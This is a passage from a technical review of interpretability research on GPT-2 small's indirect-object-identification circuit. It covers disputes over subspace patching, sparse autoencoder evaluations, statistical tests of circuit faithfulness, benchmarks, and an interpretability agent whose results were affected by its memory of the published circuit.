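Wu and colleagues also deny that DAS found anything in layer 8. They judge a direction by how often patching it produces the predicted answer, and in earlier work on another model they had reached about 85%. They read the 4% in layer 8 as a failure to find any relevant structure, and so argue that a careful user would never have been misled. They also argue that the percentage fall in logit difference can exaggerate a patch's effect. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, but the model behaves as before.

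That is a fair warning about the measure, but GPT-2 small rarely gives the two names such similar odds. Its average logit difference on these sentences was about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1. A 46.7% fall leaves odds of about 6 to 1, which is a substantial change even though the right name is still more likely. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated the objection. Four heads write the position signal and three main ones read it, so patching any one component may well fail to flip the answer, while patching three components with effects of this size would flip it reliably. Wang's team identified heads by partial effects like these, so someone extending the circuit by the same standard could easily have added the layer 8 MLP.

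In a second experiment, on factual recall, DAS found directions in the MLP layers of the larger GPT-2 XL that often flipped the model's answer to the wrong city for a landmark. Removing the disconnected part again eliminated the effect. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair. Such a direction need only encode "return this answer", and it would probably not work for other facts. This is a serious flaw if the question is what DAS finds when used properly, and it makes the IOI experiment the better evidence.

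Wu and colleagues object most broadly to the word "illusion". A network's activations vary in many directions, and nothing keeps this variation out of the directions that later weights map to zero. Even a faithful direction will therefore usually have a disconnected part. Wu and colleagues agree that pathways like the one in layer 8 will be common, but they consider them facts about the geometry of representations that a good method should be able to discover.

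Makelov and colleagues had already partly conceded this, acknowledging that the labels in their three-unit network depend on the choice of axes. If the axes are suitably rotated, the "illusory" mix carries the input straight to the output, and the original third unit becomes a combination of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. They reply that a similar rotation in GPT-2 small would have to blend MLP activations with the residual stream, although heads and MLPs seem to play different roles. Whether the layer 8 direction is an illusion therefore depends on whether one accepts components as the units of explanation. Anyone who uses Wang's circuit already does, since the circuit is a list of heads.

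Layer 8 may instead carry the position signal in two places whose effects cancel. Patching the whole layer could not rule this out, and the circuit's negative name movers show that components can work against each other. But it would be odd if every MLP layer along the route contained such a pair, and even odder if a random MLP layer did. The pathway may well reflect geometry, but it does not show how GPT-2 small does the task without patching.

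### How many heads carry the signal?

The two groups mostly agree about the circuit itself. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got nearly the same flip rates, 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. They then traced where the signal appears by patching one direction at different points, which flipped 11% of answers when done before layer 8, 48% in the output of that layer's attention heads, and 69% after the layer.

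Wu and colleagues expected to find the signal in layer 8's two S-inhibition heads, 8.6 and 8.10, but a direction learned in any single head flipped no answers. When they learned a direction across all the heads except one, leaving out 8.6 or 8.10 lowered the flip rate most, in line with Wang's account. But those two heads together flipped fewer than 20% of answers, and the rate kept rising as they added other heads. In layer 9, name mover 9.9 mattered most, but matching the whole layer's result took up to 11 of its 12 heads. They conclude that attention heads process the information in a very distributed way.

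This fits the evidence that many small contributions lie outside the 26 heads, but the flip rate probably overstates how widely the signal is spread. An answer flips only when the total change is large enough, so a head that supplies a third of the signal can score 0%. Head 8.6 scores 0% alone, although it is among the most important heads in the researchers' own test. Similarly, a 4% flip rate in the MLP does not by itself rule out a signal there. A direction learned across several heads could also combine variation in one head with influence in another, which is the problem under dispute.

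### Activations outside the normal range

Later work has examined whether a patch puts the model into a state it would never reach by itself, which is easier to measure than whether the patch creates an "illusion". *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that patches often do this. The researchers, who include Christopher Potts, a co-author of the 2024 reply, compared natural and patched activations for three common methods, including a version of DAS. The patched activations had drifted from the natural ones in every case. Some drift is almost unavoidable. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, combining the horizontal coordinate of (1, 0) with the vertical coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

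Drift can be harmless. In the three-unit network, copying the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an ordinary run on 5 gives (5, 0, 5), but they differ only in the first unit, which has no effect. Grant and colleagues call drift "pernicious" when it activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs. They build a small classifier in which one hidden unit is off for every natural input. Adding the average difference between the two classes moves both examples of class B into class A, as intended, but one of them changes class only because of the normally inactive unit. They note that a patch along a dormant direction, in Makelov and colleagues' sense, is by definition a case of drift.

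As a partial remedy, they add a term to DAS training that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small amount of this term reduced the drift without lowering accuracy. On an artificial task, directions with less drift also transferred better to new classes. They warn that reducing drift lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out. These experiments did not include the IOI circuit.

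DAS considers only straight directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed curved ones by using a flexible function to rearrange the activations before the patch and restore them afterwards. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a function can match any network to any algorithm. On the IOI task, they reached a perfect score with untrained language models with random weights. A high flip rate is therefore informative only if the search is restricted, and they see no principled way to decide how restricted it should be. The random MLP layer shows that even a search for a single straight direction can produce false positives.

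*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the problem as general. The title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon because it did not correct for the number of tests. The paper recommends repeating each analysis on a randomised network and comparing the results. The layer 8 direction fails that comparison because the random layer gave a larger effect.

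### Cores at two positions

Earlier searches looked for the position signal at the end of the sentence, usually in one direction. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) allows several directions and two word positions. Its method finds directions by multiplying a matrix of activations by a matrix of gradients and keeping the leading components, rather than by training directions to produce a desired output. The activations vary along these directions, and the output is sensitive to them. A set of them is a "core" if the model can still do the task when only the core is allowed to vary, and fails when only the core is fixed at its average.

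Schiffman scores the model by how well its preference between two names separates sentences where the first is right from sentences where the second is. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means the answers are reversed. In GPT-2 small, seven directions at the last word, just after layer 8, preserved a score of 1.000 on their own, and reversing the activation along them lowered the score to 0.012. But removing them left it at 0.951, so they can control the answer without being necessary for it. Based on Wang's estimates, one reason may be that the S-inhibition heads also transmit which name is repeated, and that this weaker signal is usually enough to favour the right name.

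Adding directions at S2 gave a core that was also necessary. It has 14 directions at S2 and two at the last word, out of 768 at each. On Wang's 15 templates, this core alone scored 1.000, and removing it left a score of 0.547. Reversing either the S2 part or the last-word part reversed nearly all the answers. When Schiffman swapped the S2 part between sentences, a linear map from that part to the last-word part predicted 87% of the change at the last word. This supports Wang's account that the signal travels from the repeated name to the end of the sentence, but does not test which heads carry it.

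Schiffman cites the warning about subspace patching as the reason for relying on ablation, but grants that ablation may push activations out of their normal range. In GPT-2 small, the choice of directions may matter less than the number. On the sentences used to find the core, the core scored 0.99 when kept and 0.53 when removed. The same number of directions, chosen only for how much the activations vary along them, scored 0.98 when kept and 0.64 when removed.

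Five larger models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, gave similar results with 49 to 143 directions. In all six models, a single direction at S2 was enough to read off the right answer but not to change it reliably. To reverse the answer, Schiffman also had to add the difference between the two names.

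## Is the circuit a sound answer key for testing other methods?

Many interpretability methods automatically search a model for circuits or meaningful directions, but they are hard to grade because nobody knows the right answer for a real language model. The IOI circuit seemed to provide one. Wang's team had named the heads, word positions and signals involved, and anyone could check whether a new method recovered them because GPT-2 small is public and takes little compute to run. In 2023 Arthur Conmy, one of Wang's co-authors, and four colleagues tested an automatic circuit finder called ACDC this way. They scored it on how accurately it sorted connections into those inside and outside the published circuits, as Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) explain in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*.

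If the answer key includes connections that the model doesn't need, or lacks ones that it does use, a method loses marks for getting those connections right. Miller and colleagues also warned that a key found with one kind of ablation can give misleading scores to methods that use another.

### Labelled features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need an answer key more than most methods. An SAE rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary that often contains thousands. Training minimizes

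squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the weights

where the weights cannot be negative and a larger λ pushes the SAE to use fewer features. Neither term measures whether the features mean anything.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a set of features with known meanings for comparison. (These are the same three researchers who had found the misleading direction in layer 8.) They described each prompt with three labels from Wang's account: the IO name, the S name, and which of the two comes first. They then recorded the queries, keys, values and outputs of all 26 heads on 20,000 prompts. The feature for "IO is Mary" is the average activation over prompts where the IO name is Mary, minus the average over all prompts. An activation is then approximately

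overall average + feature for the IO name + feature for the S name + feature for the order

To change Mary to Anna, one subtracts Mary's feature and adds Anna's. Suppose one number in a head's output averages 2 overall, 5 when the IO name is Mary and 1 when it is Anna. The features are the differences from the overall average, 3 for Mary and −1 for Anna. The edit therefore changes a value of 5.5 to 1.5, keeping the extra 0.5 that came from something else in the prompt.

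Makelov and colleagues put these features, and later the SAEs, through three tests:

1. **Reconstruction.** They replace the activations with their approximations and check that the model still does the task. They also remove the approximation, leaving only the average and the error, and check that performance falls as far as it does under mean ablation.
2. **Control.** They edit one label and compare the model's answer with its answer when they patch in the real activation from a prompt with the new label.
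3. **Interpretability.** They check how closely a feature's activity matches a simple description such as "the IO name is Mary". The score, called F1, is high only if the feature is active on most prompts that fit the description and few that don't.

Swapping a single labelled feature gave the same answer as the true intervention more than 80% of the time in every part of the circuit tested. For the S name this means little, because leaving the activation alone usually gives the same answer too. The features pass the third test by construction. But the labels could have failed, and an equally natural set (the first, second and third names in the sentence) gave a poor approximation. So the results are decent evidence that Wang's team chose the right variables.

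Makelov and colleagues also found that the query of name mover 10.0 contains both the IO name and the S name, and that the IO name in the query lowers the head's attention to that name. Because 10.0 suppresses both names, it effectively relies on position to tell them apart. The IO signal in the query comes from name movers 9.6 and 9.9, which write the name at the last word one layer earlier and do not suppress it themselves.

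The SAEs also suggest that the duplicate token heads carry different information. Heads 0.1 and 0.10 carry almost only the repeated name's identity, while 3.0 also carries its position. Head 7.3 is the only one with many features for the gender associated with a name. These observations are more tentative because they rely on automatic matching between features and descriptions. Makelov and colleagues add that Connor Kissane and colleagues (2024) also found features consistent with the circuit in SAEs trained on GPT-2 small's attention outputs.

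### How the autoencoders scored

Makelov and colleagues trained one group of SAEs on IOI sentences and another on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. For the control test, a greedy algorithm chose up to a fixed number of features to remove and add on each prompt, to bring the activation as close as possible to the target. It could choose different features for every prompt, so an SAE could do well even if nobody could interpret its features.

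With two to six changes, the IOI-trained SAEs could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the IO name. The web-trained SAEs often needed 32 or more changes to have a noticeable effect, and these edits sometimes removed nearly the whole reconstruction. They gave about as much control as a baseline of SAEs trained on IOI sentences with their feature directions frozen at random values. The comparison is a little harsh on the web-trained SAEs, since the baseline's other weights were fitted to the task's own sentences, but it is still a poor result for their features.

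The SAEs did better on interpretability. Both groups of SAEs had many features that matched simple descriptions, and in the IOI-trained SAEs, keeping only features with an F1 score of at least 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance. A feature can therefore be easy to describe but of little use for changing what the model does.

Two failures stood out, both in the query of head 10.0. Makelov and colleagues call one of them feature occlusion. The query contains both names, and ablating either one changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Yet the SAEs found features for almost all 216 possible IO names and for at most 22 of the S names. More data, larger dictionaries and different values of λ did not help. The IO features are slightly larger than the S features, and shrinking the IO features let the SAEs find more of the S features. An artificial dataset with the same difference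 in size reproduced the effect.

The other failure is over-splitting. The order of the names has only two values, but the SAEs divided it among ten or more features, each active on a small group of prompts with nothing obvious in common. Retraining with different data or a different random seed gave similar features more often than expected by chance, so overfitting is not the whole explanation. The training objective may reward splitting. On artificial data with two clusters, an SAE with many random features can achieve a lower loss than one with a single feature for each cluster.

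Makelov and colleagues say they did not tune the SAEs exhaustively and better ones may exist. This matters less for occlusion, where they tried a wide range of settings. They also acknowledge that people chose the labels. An SAE could instead represent each name as the sum of two features, each shared with another name. Such a dictionary might be useful for editing even though no single feature stands for "Mary". They think their SAEs learned something like this, which the control test allows for, unlike the F1 score.

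This use of IOI assumes less about Wang's circuit than the ACDC comparison did. The three variables have to be right, and the labelled features are evidence that they are, but the list of heads and connections doesn't have to be complete.

### Three strict tests

Shi and colleagues tested the list directly. They defined three properties an ideal circuit should have and wrote a statistical test for each. For ablation, they used activations from prompts with different names, rather than the averages Wang's team used.

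The equivalence test compares the circuit with the model one sentence at a time. If the two are equivalent, each should have the higher logit difference about half the time, and Shi and colleagues allowed anything from 40% to 60%. The IOI circuit had the higher logit difference on only 24% of sentences, so it failed. The other three circuits they took from trained models did worse, at 3% to 10%. The test measures how often the circuit falls short, not by how much, so a small but consistent shortfall is enough to fail.

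The independence test removes the circuit and compares the remainder's scores with the full model's. If the circuit performed the whole task, the two sets of scores should have no statistical relationship. Shi and colleagues measured the relationship, then shuffled the model's scores among the sentences to see how often chance produced one as strong. For IOI, the relationship was weak but unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.01), so the circuit fails this test too. They conclude that the remainder still has some information about the task. A shared influence, such as some templates being harder than others, might also produce a weak relationship.

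The minimality test checks for unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new connections and recorded how much the score changed. They repeated this 10,000 times to estimate the effect of removing an irrelevant connection. Removing a necessary connection should change the score more than 90% of these removals did. Some of the IOI circuit's connections clearly failed this test, and removing about 20% of them had little effect on faithfulness.

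This doesn't contradict Wang's minimality test, which every head passed. That test removed other heads first, while Shi's removed a connection from the intact circuit. A connection to a backup head could easily pass Wang's test and fail Shi's.

Only two of the six circuits passed all three tests, and both came from transformers whose weights had been compiled from known programs. The IOI circuit did not pass all three, but it was significantly more faithful than circuits built from random paths, even when those contained 90% of the model's connections. Removing it also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size.

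Removing the circuit did more damage than removing everything, which fits the earlier finding that replacing all 144 heads hurts less than replacing the circuit's 26. The pattern disappeared under zero ablation, and Shi and colleagues conclude that a circuit can't be judged only by the damage from removing it. For scoring other methods, a head's presence in Wang's circuit is good evidence that the head matters. The circuit is much weaker evidence that an omitted head is unimportant or that a listed connection matters.

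### Smaller sets and retrained copies

Even if the circuit were a perfect answer key, it would apply only to GPT-2 small's weights. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that Stanford researchers had trained identically except for the random seed. All six models preferred the right name at least 98.9% of the time.

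He and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differ only in which name is repeated, so that one calls for "Mary" and the other for "John". They patched a few heads at the last word from one prompt into the other, and counted a success if the model switched its answer. For each model, they took the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 combinations on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They also tested all 144 heads individually and in every possible pair.

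| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Smallest set above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 8.7, 9.0 |

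The three heads in GPT-2 small are all S-inhibition heads, which supports Wang's claim about where the signal reaches the last word. The experiment shows that these heads can control the answer while the rest of the model keeps running. It does not show that they can do the task alone, so they do not replace the 26-head circuit.

The jump from 7% to 47% to 90% is another example of flip rates understating a single head's contribution. Three of the 14 heads with the largest effects in GPT-2 small (6.1, 9.3 and 9.5) are not in Wang's circuit.

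In the retrained copies, two heads are enough, and in each copy only one pair out of 10,296 exceeds 90%. The pair always combines a head in layer 8 with one in layer 9 or 10, whereas GPT-2 small's three heads are in layers 7 and 8. The seed may not explain this difference, because the copies also scale their attention scores differently. A matching head number means little across models, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Someone testing a method on a retrained copy would need a new answer key.

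The exact number of heads needed depends on the threshold. GPT-2 small barely clears 90% with three heads and needs four to clear 95%. In the copy with seed 21, the number needed for 95% went from two to three and back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy hardly changed. He and his colleagues also warn against estimating such counts from small samples. Checking all the candidate sets on 100 prompts appeared to confirm a claim about circuit size 38% of the time when the claim was false by half a percentage point.

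### Scoring without the published circuit

The benchmark described by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, includes IOI but mostly avoids using Wang's circuit as the answer. To test a circuit-finding method, it asks for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a model *M* is

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

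where *m* is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. One score, CPR, is the area under *f* across the sizes, so it rewards circuits that do the task well. The other, CMD, is the area between *f* and 1, so it rewards circuits that behave like the model. A circuit with *f* = 1.2 gains on CPR but counts as 0.2 away from the model on CMD. This deals with an old problem with IOI, where leaving out the negative name movers could make a circuit look better.

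Mueller and colleagues also trained a separate model to do IOI with a circuit they had specified, so that the right answer would be known. They scored each method on this model by AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen connection inside the circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it.

| Method | CMD on GPT-2 small (0 is best) | AUROC on the known circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
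| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Patching every connection | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Gradient estimate, values from another prompt | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Gradient estimate, average values | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Gradient estimate in several steps, values from another prompt | 0.03 | 0.81 |

The two measures disagree sharply in places. Patching every connection is the best method on GPT-2 small but worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few examples for this slow method, and note that it tests connections one at a time. On GPT-2 small, the gradient estimate with average values does about ten times worse than its counterpart, but on the known circuit it does slightly better. CMD ablates with values from another prompt, which favours methods that do the same, much as Miller and colleagues warned. The known circuit doesn't settle which ranking to trust, because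 a circuit researchers trained into a model may be organized differently from one that ordinary training produces.

Another part of the benchmark tests methods for finding variables such as the position of a name. Its IOI experiments still use only heads that Wang's team identified in GPT-2 small, so they leave out any the team missed. In this part of the benchmark, SAE features did no better than individual neurons on other tasks and larger models, so the poor results on IOI seem less likely to be due to tuning.

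### Models that have read the answers

By 2026 the circuit had another weakness as a test, because language models had already learned about it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in 2025. They gave it the heads in a published circuit and asked it to work out what each one does. The agent could inspect attention, patch activations and write its own test sentences, and it used about 14 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then compared its explanations with the published ones. Across six published circuits, including 18 heads from Wang's, the agent looked competitive with human researchers.

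Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, without showing it any experiments. It correctly listed the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads, with their roles. They say Claude had memorized the exact components, but the five duplicate token heads it named included 1.4 and 2.2, which Wang's team did not put in that class. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of knowing the circuit.

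This would have been easy to miss. Claude never mentioned recognizing the task during the analysis, most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms, and it still got some heads wrong. To see how much it relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones:

(1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

Performance dropped substantially once α passed 0.7, so the agent was using the evidence at least partly. Below 0.7, performance barely changed, either because Claude could still detect the pattern despite the noise or because it was recalling the answer from memory. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

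Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a score that needs no published explanation. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's output nearly unchanged. For every pair of heads in the circuit, they exchanged the weights that control where each head attends and, separately, the weights that control what it writes. They then measured whether heads in the same group were more interchangeable than heads in different groups, on a scale from −1 to 1. Wang's groups scored 0.21, compared with an average of −0.28 for random groups and 0.03 for the agent's. That was the highest score among the five published groupings they tested, but it is low enough to suggest that heads with the same label often do somewhat different things.
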